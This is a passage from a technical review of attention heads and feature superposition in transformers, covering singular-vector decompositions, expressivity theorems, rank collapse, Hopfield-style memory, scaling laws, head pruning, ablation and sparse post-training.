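Because the score is linear in the query, the researchers could also divide it into parts due to order and object, plus a remainder, which was sizeable in their example. The breakdown revealed mistakes that the attention weights might have hidden, as one wrong box received some score for its order and another for its object. If the directions for order and object overlap, the share of the score attributed to each depends on which one the researchers remove first. The researchers don't know how often trained language models store such features in superposition.

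### Singular vectors as candidate features

The singular vectors of W_QK provide candidate directions without requiring a dictionary or a feature chosen in advance. They split the attention score of a head with 64 dimensions into a sum of 64 terms. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* examined these terms in GPT-2 small on 256 examples of the indirect-object task. It counted a head as active when the head put more than half of its attention on one token other than the first. It then set aside the largest group of terms whose sum was zero or less and treated the rest as the signal.

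The signal usually contained 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. The differences between heads were consistent with their functions. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mainly used one term. Head 8.6, which helps to suppress the repeated name, consistently used about six. Head 3.0, which detects identical tokens, used many, as would be expected if it has to compare everything about two tokens. The signal also contained few terms on ordinary text.

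A small count doesn't by itself show that the singular vectors correspond to features. If 64 random terms had a total only slightly above zero, removing a few of the largest would also bring the total down to zero. Interventions provided stronger evidence. Weakening the signal one head sent to another nearly always made the model worse at the task, and strengthening it made the model better. These interventions barely changed the residual stream, whose cosine similarity to the original was generally above 0.999.

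Franco and colleagues added a better control in their 2026 study of singular vectors. They followed a set of Pythia-160M heads, all involved in the same task, through training. Because tokens compete for attention, they broke down the difference between a token's score and the average score of the other tokens. This difference was spread over many singular vectors early in training, but by the end one to four typically accounted for it. The sparsity disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values. Some of the largest contributions also came from the smallest singular values, so the result wasn't simply due to a few directions with large singular values.

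We would expect this if singular vectors lined up with features, but it doesn't prove that they do. Nobody knows the true feature directions in Pythia, and some singular vectors might line up with directions that many features share. In the toy model, the average similarity between singular vectors and features was still above 0.75 when the features were clustered about as strongly as in GPT-2. It is unclear how heads in language models behave when they need to recognise more features than they have dimensions.

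### From singular vectors to circuits

ACC++, a circuit-tracing method by Franco and colleagues, takes its candidate causes from these singular vectors. It measures their effects after softmax, so a candidate that raises all the scores equally counts as having no effect. Most of the signals it found used only one singular direction.

ACC++ also shows that a head can attend to the same kind of word because of different features in different sentences. GPT-2 small completes "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" with "Kelly". Head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because of a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", which four earlier heads write there. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right answer, "Justin", comes first in its pair, so the same signal can't identify it. Head 9.9 instead relies on more general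 signals about repeated or parallel structure.

A comparison of English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the multilingual model mGPT gave a similar result. The model reused many of the same heads across languages, but some of the signals between heads were specific to one language. Circuits for closely related languages were more alike, although this is tentative because the comparison covered only four languages.

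When a language model used the descriptions of these signals to tell strong examples from random ones, its median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2 small, 0.65 for Pythia-160M and 0.60 for Gemma-2 2B. An earlier study reported 0.76 for SAE features. Some descriptions may be poor because several features share each direction, but a shortage of dimensions doesn't obviously explain Gemma's lower score, since its heads have 256 dimensions, four times as many as those of the other two models. ACC++ also can't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so any explanation that involves an MLP layer is incomplete.

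## What the mathematical theory of attention proves and leaves out

The formula for an attention head specifies its operation completely, and mathematicians have proved a good deal about what attention can compute, how it changes token vectors over many layers, and how much it can store. They have proved much less about the features that pass through attention in a trained model. Most of the theorems treat each token as a single vector or give every token its own dimension, and both choices leave out feature superposition.

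### What the head dimension limits

A head of limited dimension can't produce every attention pattern. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a head whose dimension d equals that of the residual stream, reading a text of n positions. If d is at least n and the token vectors are linearly independent, then for any pattern of positive weights, some choice of W_Q and W_K produces it exactly. If d is smaller than n, there are texts and patterns for which no choice works.

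In the positive half of the proof, the token vectors are independent, so the query and key weights can be chosen to give any table of scores. Setting each score to the logarithm of the desired attention weight produces that weight. For example, scores of −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30 give attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The negative half uses a one-dimensional model with two positions, represented by 1 and 0. The second position's query is always 0, so it must split its attention equally.

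Heads in language models are much narrower than the residual stream, and a similar limit applies to them. The logarithm of each attention weight is its score minus a constant for that query. The matrix of scores has rank at most d_head, so the matrix of logarithms has rank at most d_head + 1.

This limit applies to exact patterns, and approximate ones can need far fewer dimensions. Suppose each of 1,000 positions should attend to one other. In only two dimensions, a head could space the keys evenly around a circle and point each query at the right key, which would then always score highest. But the cosine for the next-closest key would be only 0.00002 lower, so the head would have to multiply its scores by about 117,000 to give the right position ten times as much attention. A head can therefore use fewer dimensions if its scores are precise enough. The theorem also lets the head's weights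 depend on the text, whereas a trained head has to use the same weights on every text, so the theorem doesn't establish how many features a head can recognise.

A question closer to attention superposition is whether many narrow heads can replace one wide head. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, studied the task of copying whichever candidate vector is closest to a query. One head can do this if its dimension is as large as that of the vectors. With heads of dimension r and vectors of dimension d, the number of heads must grow roughly as (d/r)^(1/ε) to reach a relative squared error of ε. For a given d, reaching a very small error takes a number of heads exponential in d.

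The lower bound already holds for two candidates at right angles to each other. It covers any rule that computes attention weights from an r-dimensional view of the candidates, including those with rotary encodings. But it assumes the query is equally likely to point in any direction, so every dimension matters equally. If a match depends on a few features, a narrow head may be enough. For short texts, adding a second, nonlinear layer also avoids the blow-up.

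Trained models sometimes run into the same kind of limit. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that transformers of various sizes failed at a regression task unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025), by contrast, finds diminishing returns from wider softmax heads, especially on long sequences. How wide a head needs to be depends on how much of the token it has to compare.

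### How many heads a function needs

An attention layer with too few heads can't compute some functions, no matter how wide the heads are. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that one attention layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits (whether the number of 1s is odd) but not the parity of k + 1 bits. This limit holds for any embedding dimension and numerical precision.

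The earlier puzzle with texts such as "A C Q" is two-bit parity in disguise, and it shows how the proof works. With one head, the amount by which the model favours T over F is a fraction N/D. D is the sum of the exponentiated scores, which is always positive. N is the same sum with each term multiplied by what the attended character writes. Each term of N depends on at most one of the first two characters, so

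N(AC) + N(BD) = N(AD) + N(BC)

Correct answers would require both terms on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative, which is impossible. With k heads, multiplying out the k denominators gives terms that each depend on at most k bits. The parity of k + 1 bits depends on all of them, so the same cancellation shows that k heads cannot compute it.

*Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) describes a two-head solution by Viswanathan that is simpler than the one given earlier. One head essentially computes "both bits are 1" and the other "at least one bit is 1". Subtracting the first from the second gives the parity.

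Other recent results establish how many heads are needed for more functions and architectures. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of heads for any Boolean function, based on the lowest degree of a polynomial whose sign gives the function's output. It also gives a ten-bit function that needs more heads than this bound. An AI model found the results and checked them in the proof language Lean. *Transformer Heads Looking for Order* (2026) allows an MLP after the attention layer and shows that checking whether all the 0s in a sequence come before all the 1s still takes two heads. One head locates the last 0 and the other locates the first 1.

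These theorems require the right answer on every input, so they have little bearing on superposition, which saves resources by allowing errors on rare inputs. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (2025) is more relevant because it allows an error of up to ε. With too few heads, two sequences that need different answers can produce almost the same head outputs. The network after the attention layer then has to magnify a tiny difference, and the number of parameters it needs grows as a power of 1/ε. The theorem proves that making one head carry several things can require more parameters later in the network, but it concerns specially constructed targets that need all of those things at once.

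### What many layers do to token vectors

Repeated attention tends to make the tokens alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied a stack of attention layers without MLP layers or skip connections, so each layer replaces the residual stream instead of adding to it. Let r_L measure how far the token vectors are from being identical after L layers. They proved that

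r_L ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) × r_0^(3^L)

where c depends on the number of heads, the head dimension and a bound on the size of the weights. If one multiplies both sides by √c, the inequality shows that √c × r is at most cubed at each layer. Starting from 0.5, it falls to at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three.

The cube comes from the form of attention. Whatever all the tokens share either adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which softmax cancels, or gives every query the same pattern. The difference between two queries' patterns therefore depends on a difference between queries times a difference between keys. The head then multiplies this by a third factor, the differences between values.

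In such a network, any feature that distinguishes one position from another would soon disappear. Actual transformers avoid this mainly because they have skip connections. Dong and colleagues showed that with skip connections, infinitely many settings of the weights keep the tokens distinct at any depth. The simplest sets all the values to zero. MLP layers can slow the collapse, but layer normalisation doesn't prevent it. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, layer normalisation leaves the rank exactly unchanged.

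Related work keeps the skip connections and treats layers as steps in time. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) describes a model with one head and no MLP layers, in which tokens move on the surface of a sphere. Each token drifts towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights proportional to exp(β x_i · x_j), so a larger β makes attention more selective. In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at a single point. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves a similar result for models that attend only to earlier tokens.

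Convergence can take a very long time, as two tokens are enough to show. If the angle between them is θ, it shrinks at the rate

2 sin θ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos θ)))

When two tokens are at a right angle, the angle between them shrinks at 0.54 radians per unit of time for β = 1 and 0.00009 for β = 10. Unrelated tokens therefore move together about 6,000 times more slowly when attention is more selective. With many tokens, this produces several clusters that stay separate for long periods, which is closer to what researchers observe in practice. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) studies the limit of infinitely many tokens, where clustering doesn't follow from the results for finite numbers. Rigollet notes that this limit can have several permanent clusters when β is large.

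In the language model ALBERT XLarge v2, the dot products between token vectors do cluster near 1 by layer 48. ALBERT uses the same weights at every layer, so it resembles the mathematical model more closely than most transformers do. The weights in the model above make similar tokens attract each other. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) allows other fixed weights and shows that the shapes the tokens settle into depend on the eigenvalues of the value matrix. None of these results identifies which features the tokens in a cluster share, because the theorems describe whole vectors.

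### Attention as a memory

In 2021 Ramsauer and colleagues linked attention to modern Hopfield networks, which recall a stored pattern from an incomplete or noisy cue. On this view, the tokens in the text are the stored patterns, the query is the cue, and softmax picks the best match.

A simple lemma in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* shows why this memory can hold so much. If the right item scores at least a and the other n − 1 items score at most b, the right item's weight is at least

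1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose there are 1,000 items, each a random vector of length 1 in 128 dimensions, and the query equals one of them. The query's dot product with that item is 1, and its dot products with the others will usually all be less than 0.3. If the head multiplies all the scores by 20, the matching item then scores at least 14 higher than any other and gets more than 99.9% of the attention. The number of items the head can tell apart grows exponentially with this gap in scores.

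Weights can also store associations, by adding them up in a matrix. To associate each key k_a with a value v_a, set

W = Σ_a v_a k_aᵀ

Reading the matrix with the unit-length key k_b returns v_b plus interference from every other pair whose key overlaps with k_b, much as in the toy model of feature superposition. With 1,000 random pairs in 128 dimensions, the interference is typically about 2.8 times as large as v_b, so recall fails. A softmax can't suppress the wrong matches because the matrix has already mixed them together. A head has both kinds of memory. It can accurately pick out one of many tokens in the text, but the rules stored in its QK and OV matrices interfere with each other.

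Both calculations use one vector for each stored item. When many features are active at each position, the softmax memory works well only if the unrelated features leave a large gap between the scores. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) extends the collapse theorem of Dong and colleagues to a model that includes the Hopfield network's hidden states.

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* also asks how many rules the query and key weights can hold. It imagines m items with m′ relations, each a rule that one item should attend to another. For any selection of the items, the layer has to find all the related pairs. Let D_K be the number of heads times the head dimension. Recovering any set of m′ relations requires D_K to be at least on the order of

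(m′ / d_model) × log(m² / m′)

One proof relies on the number of bits the query and key matrices can hold. Together they contain 2 × d_model × D_K numbers, so if each number carries a fixed number of useful bits, the layer can represent only a limited number of different sets of relations. A layer the size of GPT-2 small's has about 1.18 million such numbers. Specifying one relation among 50,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, so with one useful bit per number the layer could store at most about 70,000 relations.

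The paper constructs layers that come within logarithmic factors of the limit for relations in which each item attends to exactly one other. Small trained layers behaved similarly, going from failure to success over a narrow range of D_K, and the minimum D_K they needed was close to 1.19 m log m / d_model. In a larger test of a transformer block with fixed GPT-2 embeddings for 6,144 tokens, accuracy with several heads approached 100% as D_K grew. With a single head and a D_K of 256 or more, some runs collapsed to almost zero and the rest reached only about 81%, although each query only needed to attend to one position. The proof that one head does worse covers only the type of construction used in the paper, so a different single-head construction may do better.

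This theorem comes closest to the subject of attention and superposition, because the item vectors overlap when there are more items than dimensions. However, it covers only the case of one item at each position and leaves out what the heads write.

### What simplified attention learns

A function that a layer can represent is not always one that training will find. Theorems about training usually simplify attention first. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, removed the softmax, which gives

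o_i = Σ_j (x_iᵀ W_QK x_j) W_OV x_j

The theory considers how attention learns tasks in which the correct output is a sum of effects between pairs of tokens. The effect of token b on token a is f(a, b) w_b, where f is the strength of the influence and w_b is what b contributes. One layer can represent every such task exactly if d_model equals the number of different tokens, and no smaller dimension is enough for all of them.

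They then proved that training by gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches zero error in this setting if the output is a single number, the data are noiseless and varied enough, and the weights start from suitable values. Under similar conditions, a layer that fits the training data perfectly also works on sequences of other lengths.

The most important assumption here is that every token has its own dimension, which means token vectors need not overlap and there is no superposition. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu expect fewer dimensions to introduce only an approximation error, and they prove an approximate version of the representation theorem. But their proof of convergence requires one dimension per token, so it doesn't explain how training would determine which features overlap.

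In one experiment, they trained a layer to predict how many collisions each of 20 moving agents would have. When they encoded the agents' positions as sine and cosine waves, the learned weights unexpectedly looked nothing like the ones they had worked out by hand. After they applied a transformation that removed differences with no effect on the output, the two sets of weights were almost identical.

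Without a softmax, doubling every f(a, b) for a given b and halving w_b leaves every output unchanged. So even the division between where the layer attends and what it moves is partly arbitrary. Although other freedoms remain, softmax generally removes this one, because changing one score also changes the weights of the other tokens.

### Computing with more features than neurons

The toy models of feature superposition mainly stored features and read them back, but a model also has to compute with them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a one-layer MLP that computes the AND of every pair of m features, meaning whether both are active. It does this with a small error using about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000, while there are about 500 billion pairs. The construction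 works even if the input features are themselves in superposition.

A simpler arrangement, with inputs that don't overlap, shows how so few neurons can be enough. Each of 10,000 neurons adds up a random 5% of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. About 25 neurons include both feature a and feature b in their sums. If both features are active, all 25 output 1. If only a is active, they output 0. If a is active with an unrelated feature c, about 5% of the 25 also include c and wrongly output 1, so the average output is about 0.05 instead of 0. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once.

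Hänni and colleagues extended their construction to deep networks by adding layers that correct accumulated errors. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network of width d can then emulate a sparse Boolean circuit of width about d^1.5. For a network of width 4,096, the circuit's width would be about 260,000.

Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bounds for such computation, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). Their argument counts information, roughly as follows. Suppose a network must be able to compute any chosen set of m′ ANDs. Its weights have to specify which set, and a layer with n inputs and n outputs has n² weights, so n has to grow at least roughly as √m′. A million chosen ANDs would need a width of around 1,000 or more. (The bound doesn't apply to the task of Hänni and colleagues because that task always uses the same set, all the pairs.) Computing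 with many features therefore takes a much wider layer than storing them, since the number of features a vector can store grows exponentially with its dimension.

It is less clear whether trained networks use these constructions. Adler and Shavit note as an encouraging sign that randomly initialised networks are likely to emulate the construction of Hänni and colleagues. But *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of the all-pairs task, whereas both theoretical constructions are sparse. It also warns that computation in superposition is hard to distinguish from other ways of compressing a computation in toy models with a hidden layer narrower than the input.

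These bounds are for MLP layers and fully connected networks. The limit on relations in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* is a partial counterpart for attention. Its proof also relies on counting the information in the weights, but the limit covers only the choice of where to attend.

### Single query dimensions have no fixed meaning

A researcher might hope to interpret a head by asking what each dimension of its queries responds to, as one does with neurons. The algebra rules this out for ordinary attention. Take any invertible matrix R with d_head rows and columns, and replace the weights as follows:

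W_Q → R W_Q and W_K → (R⁻¹)ᵀ W_K

(If one writes vectors as rows, these become W_Q R and W_K times the inverse transpose of R.) The new score is

x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ Rᵀ (R⁻¹)ᵀ W_K x_j = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

because Rᵀ (R⁻¹)ᵀ is the identity matrix. Every score is unchanged, and so is everything else the model does.

For example, suppose a head has two dimensions, with the query (2, 1) and the key (1, 3). The score is 2 + 3 = 5. Now let R add the second query dimension to the first. The query becomes (3, 1), the key becomes (1, 2), and the score is still 3 + 2 = 5. A researcher who looked at the first query dimension would see 2 in one model and 3 in the other, although the models are equivalent.

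Angles between queries aren't fixed either. The same R turns the perpendicular queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The measured similarity of two queries, or of two keys, therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice unless R is restricted to rotations. This affects the earlier comparisons of features after a head has projected them, as well as PCA on queries and keys. Query-key dot products and W_QK don't have this problem, so the singular vectors of W_QK are a safer basis. Values have the same freedom, because one can replace W_V with S W_V and W_O with W_O S⁻¹.

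Rotary encodings remove most of the freedom for queries and keys. Let Θ_t be the rotation for two tokens that are t positions apart. The score is now q_iᵀ Θ_t k_j, and after the replacement it becomes

q_iᵀ Rᵀ Θ_t (R⁻¹)ᵀ k_j

This equals the original for all queries and keys only if Rᵀ Θ_t = Θ_t Rᵀ at every distance t. In the usual design, the dimensions form pairs, and each pair rotates at its own speed, so R can't mix pairs. Within each pair, R can only rotate the query and key by the same angle and lengthen one while shortening the other. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters in R from 4,096 to 64.

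A pair of dimensions in such a model therefore has a definite role, comparing content at one speed of rotation, but a single dimension within the pair still has no fixed meaning. Models usually don't rotate values, so the choice of basis within the OV circuit remains arbitrary, as it does for any query and key dimensions that a model leaves unrotated.

### What a theory of attention features would need

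A theory would first have to define an attention feature, and existing work counts features in different ways. A head that performs induction on any of 50,000 tokens could count as one feature under the definition of attention superposition above, with one attention pattern and one large matrix for copying. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* would count 50,000 relations if each token had to match itself, and Lorsa would use many one-dimensional heads. Depending on the definition, a model could therefore have fewer attention features than heads or thousands of times more.

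A capacity bound for a single head would depend on this choice. The existing bound on relations applies to a layer's total key dimension and assumes one item per position and no errors. A bound for attention features would have to include the information moved and allow for many active features at each position and occasional errors. Allowing errors could change the bound considerably.

A phase diagram would show when training gives a feature its own head, spreads it over several or drops it. There are some partial results. In the experiments on relations, the best number of heads rose roughly in line with m / d_model, the number of items per dimension. But these experiments varied the number of heads at a fixed D_K, so they show how best to divide D_K among heads, not what happens when a model has too few. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) comes closer to testing that. It trained three-layer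 transformers on a task with five possible time lags. Its theoretical solution uses one head per lag in the second layer, but when that layer had only one, two or three heads, the trained layers still followed the same overall procedure and seemed to "superpose information". The researchers could not yet interpret how. Building a phase diagram would also require varying how often features occur together and how important they are, as Elhage and colleagues did for features that share dimensions.

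Even with a good definition, a decomposition is trustworthy only to the extent that the data and weights determine it. The weights determine the singular value decomposition of W_QK when its singular values differ, but only because the method requires perpendicular directions, which overlapping features don't have. Franco and colleagues partly address this by proving that singular vectors can match features in a toy head. A similar guarantee for Lorsa or a multi-token transcoder would have to specify how sparse the attention features and how varied the texts must be for any two dictionaries that fit equally well to contain the same units.

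## Attention, superposition and model performance

Researchers measure a language model's performance mainly by its loss and its accuracy on tasks. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A loss of 3.48 gives a perplexity of about 32.5, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32.5 equally likely tokens. Task accuracy is the share of test questions the model gets right. Loss and accuracy usually improve together, but performance on one kind of task can change a lot while the average loss changes only a little.

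The idea that superposition helps models perform well can mean several things:

- Feature superposition lets a model of a given size perform better than it could with one feature per dimension.
- Attention superposition, in which heads share attention features, also improves performance.
- Removing or preventing superposition makes a model worse.

Only the claim about features sharing dimensions has much direct support, and that evidence hardly involves attention.

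### How loss depends on width

In the 2022 toy model, networks that stored sparse features in shared dimensions had lower error than networks that gave each feature its own dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the benefit of superposition by a similar comparison, between a network's reconstruction and the best one possible with perpendicular features at the same width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines how the error changes as the network gets wider.

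Their model is a variant of the 2022 one and again compresses n features into m dimensions. Feature i is present with probability p_i, and some features are much more common than others, like words in a language. When a feature is present, its strength is random between 0 and 2. To vary the amount of superposition without changing the data, the researchers used weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training and makes the network drop rare features. They also used a reversed version that pulls every feature's vector towards length 1, so the network keeps nearly all features.

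With weak superposition, the network ideally represents the m most common features and ignores the rest. The average squared strength of a feature that is present is 4/3, so the loss is

L ≈ (4/3) Σ_{i>m} p_i

If the feature frequencies p_i fall as 1/i^α with α above 1, and there are many more features than dimensions, this sum falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the width. With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

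With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the error comes from interference between them. The squared overlap between well-spread directions in m dimensions is about 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m and doubling the width halves it. This held for a wide range of frequency distributions. When a few features were much more common than the rest, the loss fell faster, with an exponent of about 2(α − 1). This rule comes from experiments, not a derivation. At equal width, networks with more superposition had lower losses, which directly supports the claim for this toy model.

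The exponent varies between toy models. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports 1.30 for a related set-up with widths from 32 to 512, so doubling the width would cut the loss by about 59%.

### The comparison with language models

Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss as

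L = C / m^a + constant

where the constant covers everything that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models from published scaling results. Both are close to the 1 that the toy model predicts under strong superposition.

They also treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps between rows of the language-model head, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any well-spread set of vectors would give the same result. For 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, the sizes in GPT-2 small, random directions have a mean squared overlap of 0.00130 and the geometric minimum is 0.00128, so training could hardly have reduced the overlap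 below its random level.

An exponent near 1 could have other explanations. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier theory in which many parts of a network do the same task with independent noise, and averaging them makes the loss fall as 1/m. This redundancy would be nearly the opposite of superposition, but Liu and colleagues think the theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need.

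Wider language models are usually also deeper, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues suggest that one part of the loss is due to limited width and another to limited depth, and that the two parts are similar in size in existing models. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) tries to separate them in the Pythia models by fitting one part and subtracting it. The results were consistent with the width part falling as 1/width and the depth part as 1/depth, but the paper calls this less conclusive than its findings on training time, because the Pythia models cover a limited range of sizes.

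The explanation doesn't involve attention. The toy model has no transformer layers and only one position, so no information moves between tokens. The matrix that Liu and colleagues measured comes after the last attention layer. When they divide the loss into parts, they place attention in the part that depends on depth, which they left for future work. Their results make it plausible that sharing dimensions lowers the loss of language models, but the results would be the same whether each attention head had one function or many.

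Liu and colleagues also propose encouraging superposition in training and point to nGPT, an architecture that keeps hidden states and rows of weight matrices at a fixed length and trains faster. But nGPT changes more than the overlap between features, so we can't credit superposition alone for the faster training.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Researchers studying how attention affects performance have mostly asked which heads matter, not whether those heads share attention features. The best-known result concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured this ability as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. The measure improved abruptly early in training, in the same short period that induction heads appeared.

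"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that induction heads form at the same point in training as in-context learning abruptly improves. Both changes could have a common cause, so the study also altered the architecture. Induction heads normally need two layers, but one-layer models could form them when each key included some of the previous token's key, and these models then showed the same abrupt improvement. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models also reduced in-context learning. For larger models with MLP layers, the evidence was mostly correlational.

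Later work has narrowed the claim. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown in a set of examples. When models were given a few examples of a task, their accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training. The two studies are compatible because the earlier one measured loss on ordinary text and this one measured accuracy on demonstrated tasks, but the importance of an induction head evidently depends on which kind of performance is measured.

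These studies show that specific attention computations affect performance, but not that superposition does. A model could get the same benefit from heads that performed only induction.

### Pruning heads

In 2019, two studies found that translation models could lose many of their heads and still translate almost as well. Voita, Talbot and colleagues gave each head an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates. They could remove 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian model while the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, fell by only 0.15 points. The last heads to be removed tended to have recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word or following a grammatical relation.

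In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig removed heads without retraining. In a translation model with 16 heads per layer, removing any single encoder head rarely made a significant difference, and some layers still worked with only one head. But when they removed heads from across the whole model, they could prune only about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of the heads in BERT, a model for classifying text, before performance dropped noticeably.

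The studies show that these models had more heads than their tasks required, but they don't show how the heads divided the work. A model that can do without most of its heads seems to have little need to represent several attention features in each, which would count against attention superposition. However, Voita and colleagues kept training while they pruned, so the remaining heads could take over functions from those being removed, and each might have ended up with more functions than before. Translation is also a narrower task than predicting text of every kind.

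### What ablation can show when other heads compensate

Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit of the correct answer. A later head, B, normally adds nothing but adds 1.5 if A's output is missing. Removing A then lowers the logit by only 0.5:

−2 + 1.5 = −0.5

This total measures how much the model's answer depends on A, but using it alone would underestimate A's contribution in the intact model by a factor of four. Removing A while holding the later heads at their original outputs would reveal the full contribution of 2.

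This happens in real models. The original study of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small found "backup" heads that copy the right name when the heads that usually do so are missing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that compensation is usually incomplete and varies greatly between texts. Some of it comes from the final layer normalisation rather than backup heads. Removing a head's output can shorten the residual stream vector, and the normalisation then scales up what remains.

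A large drop in performance after ablating a head is also ambiguous. Setting the head's output to zero can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, and this may itself cause later layers to fail. Researchers often reduce this problem by substituting the head's average output or its output on another text. Even then, ablation shows only which heads a behaviour depends on, and many behaviours may depend on the same general-purpose head.

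Ablation could in principle help detect attention superposition, since removing a shared head should damage several attention features by different amounts. In the toy model with five attention features in two heads, the features formed a pentagon. If each feature has a unit-length pair of loadings on the two heads, removing the first head removes a fraction of the feature's output equal to the square of its first loading. With one corner of the pentagon on the first head's axis, one feature loses 100% of its output, two lose 65% each and two lose 10% each. But two heads that merely mixed two features would also produce partial losses, and compensation by later heads would blur the pattern. To identify superposition, one would have to know the features in advance and count them.

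Testing whether attention superposition improves performance would require training pairs of same-size models that differ only in whether heads can share attention features. No one has done this for language models. The evidence that superposition helps comes from toy models in which sharing heads reduced the error, including one whose attention patterns were given rather than learned. Anthropic's single-head transcoders fit worse, but they were descriptions of an already trained layer, so their fit doesn't show how well a model without sharing would perform.

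### Making attention sparse after training

Several groups have instead built or retrained models to be simpler and measured any loss in performance. These experiments can show whether a model needs attention as complex as it usually is. They can't directly test how removing attention superposition affects performance, because nobody has established that the original models had it.

Draye and colleagues, whose sparse post-training came up earlier as a possible test for redundancy, describe it more fully in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They add a gate to every connection between two positions. The gate is open with probability σ(q_i · k_j), where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero, which softmax alone can't do. Training then solves

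minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

where τ is a limit close to the original model's loss. The penalty on open gates grows automatically while the loss is below the limit and shrinks when it is above.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Limit on loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections that remain | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of the limit. GPT-2 read texts of 64 tokens in this experiment, so each head kept about five of the 2,080 possible connections to current and earlier tokens. The increase in loss looks very small, but the comparison favours the sparse models, because they received up to 1.2 million extra training steps and the original models did not. A preliminary test on a Llama model with a billion parameters was better controlled, because the dense and sparse versions received the same extra training. The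 dense version found a hidden fact in a long text 91.8% of the time, and the sparse version 91.9%.

Circuits became much smaller. On a task that involved copying a repeated sequence of letters, explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer took 61 heads before and 9 after. Across all tasks, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. In attribution graphs for GPT-2, accounting for 90% of the link between two features took 3.4 times fewer heads on average.

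That last figure is relevant to attention superposition because it suggests that models can work without much of the spreading of single links over many heads. However, on two tasks, the dense and sparse versions of GPT-2 shared only 40 to 50% of their most important heads, so we can learn little from the sparse model about whether the original heads were in superposition.

Draye and colleagues showed that attention was sparser and circuits were smaller, but not that heads were less polysemantic. A head with five connections in each text could still join split words in one text and match names in another, and circuits for single tasks would not reveal this.

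### Weight-sparse transformers

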